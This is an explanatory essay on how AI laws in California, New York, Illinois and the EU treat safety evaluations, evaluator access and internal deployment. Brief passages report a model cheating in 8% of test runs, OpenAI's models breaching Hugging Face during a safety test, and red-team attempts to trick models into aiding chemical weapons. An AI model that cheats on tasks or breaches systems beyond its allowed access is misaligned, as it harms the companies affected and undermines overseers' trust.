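# Safety Evaluation in AI Law: Development, Deployment or Neither

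## What a safety evaluation is and what its legal label decides

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, that could cause serious harm, or of how well the model's safeguards work. The companies that train the most capable models (their developers) run these tests themselves and sometimes let outsiders run them. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois now place safety duties on these developers, and many of the duties begin with an event such as a model's release to customers. An evaluation may come before that event, form part of it, or fall outside it. Where it falls can affect whether anyone can require the test, who gets to see the model, and who learns the results.

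An evaluation is usually a set of tasks with a rule for scoring what the model does. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a private testing company, includes a test of safeguards in which attackers try to trick a model into helping with chemical weapons. The score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. Gray Swan also tests for a bad tendency by giving models ordinary jobs in 25 scenarios and counting how often they cheat. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs.

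Definitions of "safety evaluation" vary. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) limits the term to tests of a model's propensity to cause harm and excludes tests of specific capabilities. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) includes capability tests as well. The broader definition suits the legal questions better, because a lawmaker worried about biological weapons also needs to know what a model could do if someone bypassed its refusals.

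A safety evaluation does not certify that a model is safe. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, described independent evaluations as snapshots and judged the science too young to declare a system safe. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the worst behavior testers find sets only a lower limit on the worst the model could do.

### Who tests, and when

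The developer tests a model first and has the most ways to test it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed sets of tests, monitoring while a model trains and while employees use it, and adversarial audits, which stress-test the model's behavior. Outside testers include commercial contractors, independent bodies such as the nonprofit METR, and government bodies such as UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues report that government tests before release found problems that developers then fixed. Contractors' work can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp describes a request for a harder cybersecurity test, in which models must exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Knowledge of one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

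These outsiders do different jobs. OpenAI distinguishes among independent evaluations, reviews of its own methods, and sessions in which subject experts try a model on real tasks from their field. Outsiders can also take part in an evaluation without being in charge of it. Singapore and the United Kingdom led a joint exercise among government institutes in 2025. Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any of the models.

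Testing can happen at any stage of a model's life. During training, a developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, and can test or share them. Outsiders who get early access usually receive a near-final version, rarely more than a few weeks before launch. Internal use means real work inside the company that built the model, whether or not anyone outside ever gets it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review that comes before internal deployment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers METR's month-long pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. After release, a company like Gray Swan can test whatever the public can buy.

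Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research, thinks release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims would already do harm during training or internal tests. At least one event supports this view. In July 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Earlier testing would not remove this danger and might make it arise sooner, but it would at least give the developer a warning before employees started to rely on the model.

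### What an evaluator gets to see

How much a test can establish depends heavily on the evaluator's access. Brundage and colleagues start with black-box access, where the evaluator sends the model inputs and reads the outputs, much as a customer does. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). White-box access gives a complete view, including the model's weights, the numbers set in training. They separately describe outside-the-box access, which covers training data, source code, logs and the company's own documents.

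The terms for levels of access are not yet standardized. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify access to the chain of thought as black-box access. They classify fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own data, as gray-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues place custom fine-tuning outside the box. A contract or statute that promised "gray-box access" without defining it would therefore leave room for dispute.

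These differences affect the result. When a model refuses an ordinary query, an evaluator cannot easily tell whether it is unable to help or has been trained to refuse. A "helpful-only" version, which has not had that training, removes much of the doubt, but it is also the version a developer would least want leaked.

An evaluator with access to a company can learn things that querying its model would not reveal. For *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of an Anthropic risk report, METR could draw on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the case for this kind of access: some evidence about safety would help attackers or competitors if published, so outsiders read it in confidence and report their conclusions.

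Access also includes time. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluation windows before release ranged from under a week to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can use existing tools to find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests, build custom software around the model or rerun tests that failed. Longer windows require more supervision from the developer and may delay a launch.

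### Why product law begins with a sale

Laws whose duties begin at release follow a pattern from the regulation of toys, boilers and machinery. In EU product law, the central event is "placing on the market", which DG GROW (2024), the European Commission department responsible for the single market, defines as making a product available in the EU for the first time. A company makes a product available when it supplies it for distribution, consumption or use in the EU in the course of business, even for free. Each individual product can be placed on the market only once. Physical delivery is unnecessary. According to UK government guidance, an offer or agreement to transfer ownership, possession or a similar right is enough, as long as the manufacturing stage is over.

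According to the European Commission, the date determines which requirements that individual product must meet. This is sensible because outsiders can observe a sale and date it, and the sale is when a maker's mistake starts to endanger the public. Until then, a faulty boiler mostly endangers people in the factory, and other laws protect them.

Most of what happens to a product before its sale does not count as reaching the market. The main guide is the Commission's Blue Guide, which ICAEW (2022), an accountants' body, describes as not legally binding but key to interpreting the rules. Under the Blue Guide, a product that a firm makes for its own use does not reach the market unless the particular law covers own use, a point that EDANA's *The Implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation* repeats for makers of nonwoven fabrics. A pre-production unit also does not reach the market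 if the maker transfers it for testing while it still counts as in manufacture. For example, lending a pre-production boiler to a test laboratory is part of manufacturing it.

AI models don't fit this pattern well. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace AI rules to assumptions from product regulation: development ends before deployment begins, the risk comes from use outside the company, and legal duties begin when the product enters the market. But a developer can use a model for consequential work long before selling it, often with fewer safeguards than customers get and with access to the company's code. The developer can also keep training the model the whole time, so "after the manufacturing stage" has no obvious date.

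Other industries show that oversight can start before a sale. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing. Those systems need expert inspectors with standing access, so they take much more work to set up than a rule that takes effect on launch day. But where a law depends on launch day, someone has to decide whether a test counts as coming before or after it.

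### Three labels and four consequences

A test can count as development, as part of making the model. In that case, duties that begin at release do not yet apply.

If a safety evaluation counts as deployment, giving a tester access to the model is a kind of release, and the developer's release duties begin at that point. If a law required developers to publish their test results on deployment, for example, the developer would have to publish a report before the tester had tested anything.

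A statute can also treat a test as neither development nor deployment. It can simply exclude test access from its definition of deployment, as the California, New York and Illinois laws do for access given mainly for evaluation, or it can give tests their own rules. These approaches differ considerably in practice, because an exclusion alone leaves the parties to agree on the terms of the test.

The label can decide who may require a test. If testing is a condition of lawful release, a regulator can withhold permission or punish a company that releases an untested model. That power is weak over a model still in training, and weaker over one the company never plans to sell. Without a legal requirement, outside testing depends on the company's goodwill. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at METR, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, evaluators "have to stay on their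 good side".

An evaluation's legal label can also affect who gets access to a model. Developers generally decide who sees a model and in what form, and a legal power to require a test does not necessarily include the power to choose who runs it. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A label can give outsiders a claim to access at a particular stage, but it can also make developers less willing to share a model if doing so always triggers the duties that apply to a release.

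Inspection concerns the developer more than the model. An inspector wants to see files and logs and talk to staff, perhaps to learn whether the company ran the tests it describes. If an agency's powers cover only products on the market, it may have no right to see those files while the model is in development, even when the developer makes the important decisions then.

Publication depends on what the developer must disclose and what the evaluator is free to say. A label can settle the developer's duty by fixing when a report is due. It may do little for the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluations nearly always run under confidential contracts that set the scope, the access and the right to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supported both more transparency about testing before deployment and safe harbors, meaning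 legal protection, for outside evaluators.

Excluding an activity from "deployment" sometimes creates a loophole for developers, because a duty that would have applied no longer does, and the public may learn nothing about the test. It can also help evaluators. A developer that can lend them an unfinished model without triggering its release duties has less reason to refuse, or to wait until the last week before launch, when a bad result is hardest to act on. Whether the public gains overall depends on what else the law requires. Making loans easier does little good if no developer has to make one and the contract keeps the findings secret.

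### A running example

A developer lends a new, unreleased model to an outside evaluator for three weeks. The developer then uses the model inside the company for two months, for real work such as writing code, before releasing it to customers.

The evaluator has time to find the obvious weaknesses and probably not much more. Employees then rely on the model for far longer than the evaluator had to examine it. The developer may also keep changing the model, so the version customers receive nearly three months after the loan began may differ from the one the evaluator tested. The release to customers is deployment on any ordinary reading, but whether the three weeks of evaluation and the two months of employee use count as development, deployment or neither depends on whose definitions apply.

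## How California, New York and Illinois define "deploy"

Under all three states' laws, a developer can lend an unreleased model to an outside evaluator without deploying it. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act reached its final form in March 2026. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

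### The definition, part by part

Section 22757.11(e) of *California SB 53* (2025), as archived by AGORA, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a "third party" that can then use, change or copy it, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Section 1420(5) of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording.

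A model counts as a frontier model once its training has taken more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. An early checkpoint may not have reached that threshold, in which case it doesn't seem to be a frontier model yet, and sharing it for any purpose would not be deployment. In California and New York, the company is already a frontier developer at that stage, because those laws count anyone who has started training a model and intends to pass the threshold.

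A developer can make a model available without selling it, and one recipient is enough. None of the three laws defines "third party". Employees are presumably not third parties, so a company does not deploy a model by using it internally, though other duties apply to that use. It is less clear whether a sister company is a third party. The laws define "affiliate", but they use the term in adding up revenue to determine which developers are large.

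An evaluator who sends a model thousands of test questions is using it, and one who fine-tunes it is modifying it. Without the exclusion, giving an evaluator access to a model would therefore usually count as deployment. Whether the exclusion applies depends on the "primary purpose", a term the laws also leave undefined. Grammatically, it refers to the purpose of making the model available, so the developer's reason for granting access probably matters more than what the evaluator later does with the model.

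The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* excludes access for "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model from its definition of "deploy." The California and New York definitions don't include "researching." Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definitions as closely tracking those of the other two states, and most of them do. But the added word could matter to a university group that wants to study how a model represents grammar. The group is researching the model, but it isn't helping to develop it and may not be evaluating it in any ordinary sense. The word was already in the Illinois General Assembly's text of the second Senate amendment. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) dates the filing of that amendment to May 19, 2026, ten days before the bill cleared both houses.

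### How the wording developed

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which both houses passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), attached duties to making a model available for commercial or public use, and to the developer's own use of the model "for a purpose not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of it, with a further exception for legal compliance. The summary at the front of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) also uses the word "exclusively".

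Before either event, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm. The developer also had to keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat its tests and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If the remaining risk was unreasonable, it could not go ahead.

A rule like this needs an exception for evaluation, because a developer can't assess a model before using it if running the assessment is itself a use. The June 2024 summary in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists the duties that came "before using" a model and mentions no such exception. This is only weak evidence that the bill lacked one at the time, because the same committee's September 2025 summary of SB 53 also omits the evaluation exclusion, even though the enacted law contains it.

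Under SB 53, the developer's own use no longer triggers the public report. The bill had the "primary purpose" wording by July 2025, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analyzed it.

New York's first definition was closer to SB 1047's. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version the legislature first passed, defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it foreseeably available to third parties. The definition had exceptions for training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with federal or state law. A company that used an unreleased model to work on its own code would have been deploying it.

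Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text. The compromise kept some of New York's provisions and replaced much of the rest. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists some key definitions among the parts that now match California's.

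That exchange removed the words "to use." Hochul's objection was general, so the removal may have been more a by-product of adopting California's text than a decision about internal use.

| Text | What counts as the triggering event | What the text excepts | Does the company's own use count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | The developer's own use, or making the model available for commercial or public use | Own use exclusively related to training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance | Yes |
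| RAISE Act as first passed (2025) | Use, or making the model foreseeably available to third parties | Training or developing the model, evaluating this or other frontier models, legal compliance | Yes |
| SB 53 (2025) and the amended RAISE Act (2026) | Making the model available to a third party | Access primarily for developing or evaluating the model | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Making the model available to a third party | Access primarily for researching, developing or evaluating the model | No |

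The later laws are easier on developers because fewer events trigger the duties and the exception for evaluation no longer requires evaluation to be the only purpose. Under SB 1047, a developer that tested a model internally and also used it to write some product code would have lost the exception, because the use was no longer exclusively for evaluation. Under the later laws, a developer can share a model for more than one reason and keep the exception, as long as the main reason is evaluation or development.

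The later laws also have no separate exception for legal compliance. If another law required a developer to give a model to a government tester, the developer would have to rely on the words "developing or evaluating", which would probably be enough.

### What the developer must publish

Deployment matters to the public mainly because a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue including its affiliates, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It can put all this in the system card, the technical document that many companies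 already publish with a new model. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format.

Lending a model to an evaluator isn't deployment, so the developer doesn't have to produce a report when it does this. Even after release, the developer has some control over when the next report is due, because its own framework must describe how it decides that a modified model has changed enough to need one.

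The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to publish the results of assessments by outside contractors and the time and extent of the contractors' access before deployment. Developers would also have had to disclose whether the contractors were independent and what limits the developer had placed on their work or on what they could tell the public and government officials. Of these details, the September version kept only the "extent" of the contractors' involvement, which is a vague term. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the September text, presents the simpler disclosure rules as one of several changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

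Outside firms lost some protection in the same round of changes. The July bill restricted contracts that would prevent firms working on catastrophic risk from giving information to the Attorney General. The September version removed contractors from the whistleblower protections but kept those protections for employees.

Under the enacted laws, a developer might satisfy the "extent" requirement with one sentence, such as "An outside organization tested the model for biological risks." A reader wouldn't learn how long the organization had to test the model, or whether its contract let the developer approve the findings. The summary of results might include some of this information, but only for assessments that the developer carried out under its own framework.

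The developer can also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

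These provisions don't give evaluators a right to see a model. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess risk. The California committee's September analysis describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, without setting particular standards. A company that uses no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. Illinois grants a right of access to company materials, but only to the auditor who checks the company's compliance each year.

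It is slightly unclear when Illinois starts requiring transparency reports. The statute delays the framework and the audit until January 1, 2028, but sets no later date for the reports, which suggests that they are due from January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the reports among duties it introduces with the 2028 date, whereas Levi and colleagues attach that date to the framework and the audit. The difference matters little in practice, because a developer that releases a model nationwide in 2027 will owe a report in California and New York anyway.

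### The three-week loan

The developer in the running example lends its unreleased model to an evaluator for three weeks, uses it internally for two months, and then releases it. Suppose the developer is large and the model is above the compute threshold.

During the three weeks, the developer makes the model available to a third party, but mainly for evaluation, so this isn't deployment under any of the three states' laws. During the two months of internal use, no third party has the model, so the developer still hasn't deployed it. Releasing the model to customers is deployment, and the developer must publish its transparency report by that day. That may be when the public first hears of the evaluation, almost three months after it began. The developer doesn't have to disclose that the evaluator had only three weeks or that training continued afterwards. If the developer cancels the release,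 it never has to publish a transparency report.

The RAISE Act as first passed would also have exempted the three weeks. But it would have treated the model as deployed on the first day the developer's employees used it for ordinary work, two months before customers got it. By then, the developer would have needed a published safety protocol and safeguards against unreasonable risk. It would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation, compared with $1 million under the amended act.

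The earlier text required the developer to publish the protocol, including a description of its testing procedure, but only to keep the test results on file. The amended act requires the developer to publish a summary of the results. New Yorkers may therefore learn more at release under the amended act, although they would have learned something earlier under the old text.

### Hard cases for "primary purpose"

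The three-week loan is easy to classify because its only purpose is evaluation. Many other arrangements have several purposes, and the laws list no factors for deciding which is primary.

In a customer preview, a developer might sell 50 companies early access to a model so that they can build products with it and make it available to their own users. Even if the developer asks the companies to report dangerous outputs, this looks like deployment. The developer's best reply would be that the preview is part of "developing" the model, a word the laws do not limit to safety work. Companies run previews partly to improve the product, so nearly any preview could count as development if that argument succeeded.

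A court would presumably look at how the arrangement worked in practice, including whether customers could use the model for live business, whether they had assigned tests to complete, whether access ended when the testing did, and whether anyone at the developer read the reports. Payment alone shouldn't settle the question, since an evaluator might also pay for computing time. If customers would have wanted the same access without the feedback form, evaluation probably wasn't the primary purpose.

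A restricted release is harder to classify. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations to secure their software under a program called Project Glasswing. Of the three laws, only California's was in force when the program began. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) discusses the model.

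If the model was above the compute threshold, Project Glasswing was probably deployment. The organizations received the model for use and examined their own software with it. The exclusion applies to evaluating "the frontier model", so using the model to evaluate something else doesn't qualify. The small number of recipients doesn't matter, because the definition requires only one third party. On this reading, Anthropic owed a transparency report by the time the first organization got access, even though the public could not use the model.

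The program's declared aim was to secure the participants' software, and what Anthropic learned about the model looks secondary to that, so the exclusion seems not to apply. A developer can learn a lot about a model's hacking ability by watching experts use it on real software, and may want that information before deciding on a wider release. If the program's main purpose had been to inform that decision, the exclusion might have applied. Illinois's extra word would not bring the program within the exclusion, since the research would still have to be about the model.

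An evaluator might also use a developer's model for its own research. Suppose a nonprofit receives a model to test whether it will sabotage code, but sometimes uses it to analyze data for an unrelated paper. Providing the model should still fall within the exclusion, because the developer granted access for the test. That could change if the developer knew from the start that the nonprofit wanted the model mainly for the paper.

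If the nonprofit's research is about the borrowed model, Illinois clearly excludes the loan from its definition of "deploy", and California and New York probably do too if the work resembles evaluation. If the nonprofit mainly wants the model to grade other companies' models, the current laws offer less protection than the first RAISE Act, which expressly excepted the evaluation of "other frontier models". This is strange because using one model to grade another is useful safety work and doesn't give customers access to the borrowed model. A cautious developer could state the loan's main purpose in the contract and limit other uses.

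New York is better placed than California to clear up these cases because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the requirement doesn't cover "deploy".

### Whether the exclusion is a good idea

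The best reason for the exclusion is that release duties would discourage early testing. A developer that lent out a model for testing would have to publish a transparency report, which would reveal the model to competitors and require a release date that might not exist yet. If the developer then fixed a problem and sent back a substantially modified version, it would have to publish a second report. No state requires these loans, so developers would probably make fewer of them if they were more burdensome.

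This is a prediction about incentives, not a measured effect. Writing the report is probably a small burden for a large developer that already publishes system cards, but having to reveal a model months early is a more plausible deterrent.

The objection is that tests of unreleased models stay out of public view. If an evaluator found that a model readily helps with weapons, the developer could cancel the release while its employees kept using the model. No transparency report would mention the test. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their assessments of risk from internal use, which no major developer was doing at the time, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The legislature then removed the requirement, and developers now send summaries of those assessments to the state in confidence.

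Repealing the exclusion wouldn't solve this problem. Developers would have to publish reports about the unreleased models they lent to outsiders, but could still publish nothing about those they kept in-house. The rule would therefore place the greatest burden on the companies most open to outside testing.

A better rule would keep the exclusion but set a separate disclosure deadline for outside tests. For example, within six months of a test, a developer might have to publish how long the evaluator had access, how independent it was and any limits on its findings, whether or not the model had been released. The July 2025 bill already had language for most of these items. New York's office might be able to adopt such a rule without new legislation, because section 1429 of the amended act lets it consider further publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency.

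## Market placement and the research exclusions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no equivalent of the state laws' exclusion for lending a model to an evaluator. Whether the Act applies depends on two events from product law, placing on the market and putting into service, and on two exclusions for research. One exclusion covers testing before launch, which seems to leave most evaluations of new models outside the Act. But the Act also requires providers (its term for developers) of the most capable models to evaluate them, and an evaluation is most useful before launch.

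### Models and systems

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, a model is essentially a set of weights, and a system is a particular setup that puts a model to use. A chatbot, for example, is a system that combines a model with an interface, instructions and perhaps a search tool. The Act was originally meant to cover only systems with a specific purpose. Lawmakers added the rules on models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and LawAI finds the resulting distinction somewhat artificial.

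The European Commission's questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, explain that the rules for a system depend on how people use it, whereas the rules for a general-purpose model apply whatever its eventual use. The Act bans some systems outright and sets rules for those with "high-risk" uses, which according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) include employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The rules for general-purpose models include a duty to evaluate those with systemic risk for large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

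### Two events and the recital that connects them

Article 3(9) applies the product-law meaning of "placing on the market" to AI systems and general-purpose AI models. The term still means the first supply on the Union market "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the supply is free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list examples of such supply, including a download, a cloud service, a chatbot and an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model.

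Article 3(11) defines "putting into service", which applies only to systems. A provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use in the Union, for its intended purpose, either to a deployer or for the provider's "own use". A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority. The words "own use" suggest that a company can put a system into service without a customer.

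The Act's scope clause, Article 2(1)(a), covers providers that place systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market (INNOQ, *Article 2*). On a literal reading, a company that trains a model and keeps it in-house never comes under the model rules.

Lawmakers had already written the rules on first use with systems in mind, which may partly explain the difference. A set of weights also does nothing until someone connects it to software, so it is hard to separate the first use of a model from the first use of some system. Pistillo (2026), in the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, raises the possibility that lawmakers saw no need to mention putting models into service because Recital 97 already dealt with it.

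Recital 97, one of the numbered explanations that come before the EU AI Act's articles, covers providers that build their own model into their own system. If the provider then sells that system or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A company's own use of a system can therefore count as market placement of the model inside it. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights.

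The European Commission describes this exception differently in two documents. In its questions and answers, the older document, the Commission adds the condition that the model must not have systemic risk, also citing Recital 97. On that reading, frontier models never qualify. In the guidelines, the Commission lists examples of market placement, including the use of a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service or that affect people's rights in the Union, but doesn't mention systemic risk in that entry. A company that used a frontier model only to summarize staff meetings would therefore have placed it on the market under the questions and answers, but this is less clear under the guidelines.

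### Two exclusions for research

Article 2(6), in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. This second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which has its own rules.

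A university might train a small model with a hidden flaw to see whether auditors can find it. Article 2(6) excludes the model itself from the Act for as long as its purpose is research, so the university can keep using it for years. A company testing its next commercial model relies instead on Article 2(8), which excludes the testing only until the model or system reaches the market or goes into service.

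*Recital 25*, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, likewise excludes "product-oriented" research from the Act only until the product goes on the market or into service. As Pistillo notes, the recital also keeps other systems within the Act when people use them for research. An ordinary chatbot, for example, is still covered when a chemistry laboratory uses it for research.

The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A developer testing an unreleased commercial model can therefore argue both that the Act excludes the activity and that the model isn't yet legally a general-purpose model.

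### Whether a company's own use triggers the Act

An exclusion that lasts until a model goes "into service" ends much sooner if internal use counts as service. Pistillo examines four ways the Act might cover a system that a company uses only internally.

The most direct argument that the Act covers internal use is that such use counts as putting a system into service. The Act covers providers that put systems into service, and its definition of that term includes supply for own use. Pistillo reads "supply" as making available, which a company does when it gives its employees access. The definition of an AI system doesn't distinguish internal systems from external ones, and a system's intended purpose, which its provider decides, can be internal work. Article 2 contains no general exclusion for internal use. If all these premises hold, a developer puts a system into service when it gives it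 to staff in a European office. Pistillo thinks it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union". They might have to decide, for example, whether it covers a system that runs on American servers while an engineer uses it from Paris.

A more ambitious argument is that internal use places a system on the market. Supply can be free, so a commercial activity need not involve a sale. Pistillo notes that the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity, and that the Commission lists some internal processes as market placement. But he doubts that this reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words, and it would remove most of the difference between the two events. The Blue Guide's general rule that products made for a firm's own use don't reach the market also counts against it.

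The Act also applies to deployers located in the Union. A deployer is someone who uses a system under their own authority, and the definition doesn't restrict the kind of use. A developer's European office could therefore qualify even if the company built the system elsewhere. This argument needs fewer assumptions than the others but would have less effect, because the duty to evaluate a general-purpose model falls on its provider.

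The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the Union if people use a system's output inside it. Output includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Pistillo imagines a foreign company that uses an internal system abroad to automate AI research and sends the results to staff in Europe, who use them without accessing the system itself.

Even if all four arguments succeeded, they would bring only the system within the Act. A system that writes code for its own developer is probably not high-risk. Even if it were, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the duties for the listed high-risk uses now start only on December 2, 2027. For safety evaluations, it matters much more whether the rules on models also apply.

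Pistillo considers the objection that Article 2(1)(a) covers models only when a provider places them on the market. One of his three replies is to read market placement broadly enough to include use in the provider's own business, but this reading has the weaknesses already described. Another is that excluding internal models would be odd, because the Act would apply to an internal tool built on a weak, specialized model but not to one built on a frontier model. He admits that this result might fit the Act's design, because some commentators regard the model rules as a lighter version of the system rules.

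The reply he finds more persuasive uses Recital 97. The models that frontier companies use internally are usually general-purpose models, which need tools, permissions and computing resources to do useful work, so the company builds them into systems. When the company gives such a system to its staff, it puts the system into service for its own use, and Recital 97 then treats the model inside as placed on the market. Only a model not built into a working system would not be covered. Kwon and Casper also think this reasoning would cover most models in operational use inside a company.

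The last step is the weakest because recitals aren't binding. Pistillo cites a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that a recital can help to interpret a law. But when he discusses a different recital, he relies on the principle that recitals can't depart from a law's provisions. A developer could use this principle against him by arguing that Article 2(1)(a) leaves out developers' own use of their models and a recital can't add it. The natural reply is that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means, a phrase the article uses. This seems the better view, and the European Commission repeats the recital's rule in its guidelines, but a court could disagree.

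### How far the research exclusions reach

A company that uses a model to automate AI research might claim that the model is exempt under Article 2(6). Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow. The word "specifically" suggests that it covers only models built for science, and "sole" rules out a second purpose. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research, though the Act defines neither.

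To distinguish scientific research from product-oriented research, Pistillo looks at the scale of the work and its purpose. He borrows these tests from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which has a similar pair of categories. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance per year. Product research aims to develop a product or substance and can extend to full-scale production. A "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw they want to study, would count as scientific on both tests. Finding ways to use computer chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

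Pistillo acknowledges problems with both tests. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific project, and the EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly, without reference to size. Purpose is also hard to pin down, because a discovery from basic research can end up in the next commercial model. It is also unclear how the exemption applies to a general-purpose model inside a system built only for science. Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models, so one might be exempt while the other isn't. These problems don't arise for a frontier model that also writes product code, because it has more than one purpose.

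Pistillo finds Article 2(8) easier to reconcile with his position. He reads it as covering the period before any deployment, internal or external, so the exclusion applies to the work of making a system and ends when the company starts to use it. Apollo Research's summary of the argument lists planning, the main training and later improvements among the excluded activities. Pistillo leaves open whether Article 2(8) covers all of these or only some.

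This reading depends on knowing when use begins. Kwon and Casper observe that a model can move gradually from experiments to work the company relies on, with no clear moment of deployment. If ten engineers try an unfinished model on real code and report its mistakes, they are both testing it and using it. Article 2(8) doesn't specify how much useful work a model can do during testing before it counts as put into service.

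Pistillo concludes that the provisions are consistent and that the Act generally applies to internal deployment, except for purely scientific models and work done before any deployment. He still calls the question open, and no court has settled it. LawAI, writing after several AI safety incidents in 2026, is also less certain that the Act applies to internal models than to marketed ones.

### Duties that seem to begin too early

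Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, and to assess and reduce risks that "may stem from the development" of those models. If the Act did not cover pre-launch testing, the duty to evaluate would begin only at launch, when the provider should already have finished an evaluation.

The European Commission acknowledged the problem in its questions and answers. It said the exclusion in Article 2(8) applies "as a general matter", then listed duties that concern the development of models intended for the market. Providers must notify the Commission that a model will pass the compute threshold, document its training and testing, and assess its systemic risks. The Commission didn't explain how these duties fit with the exclusion, but it promised further clarification.

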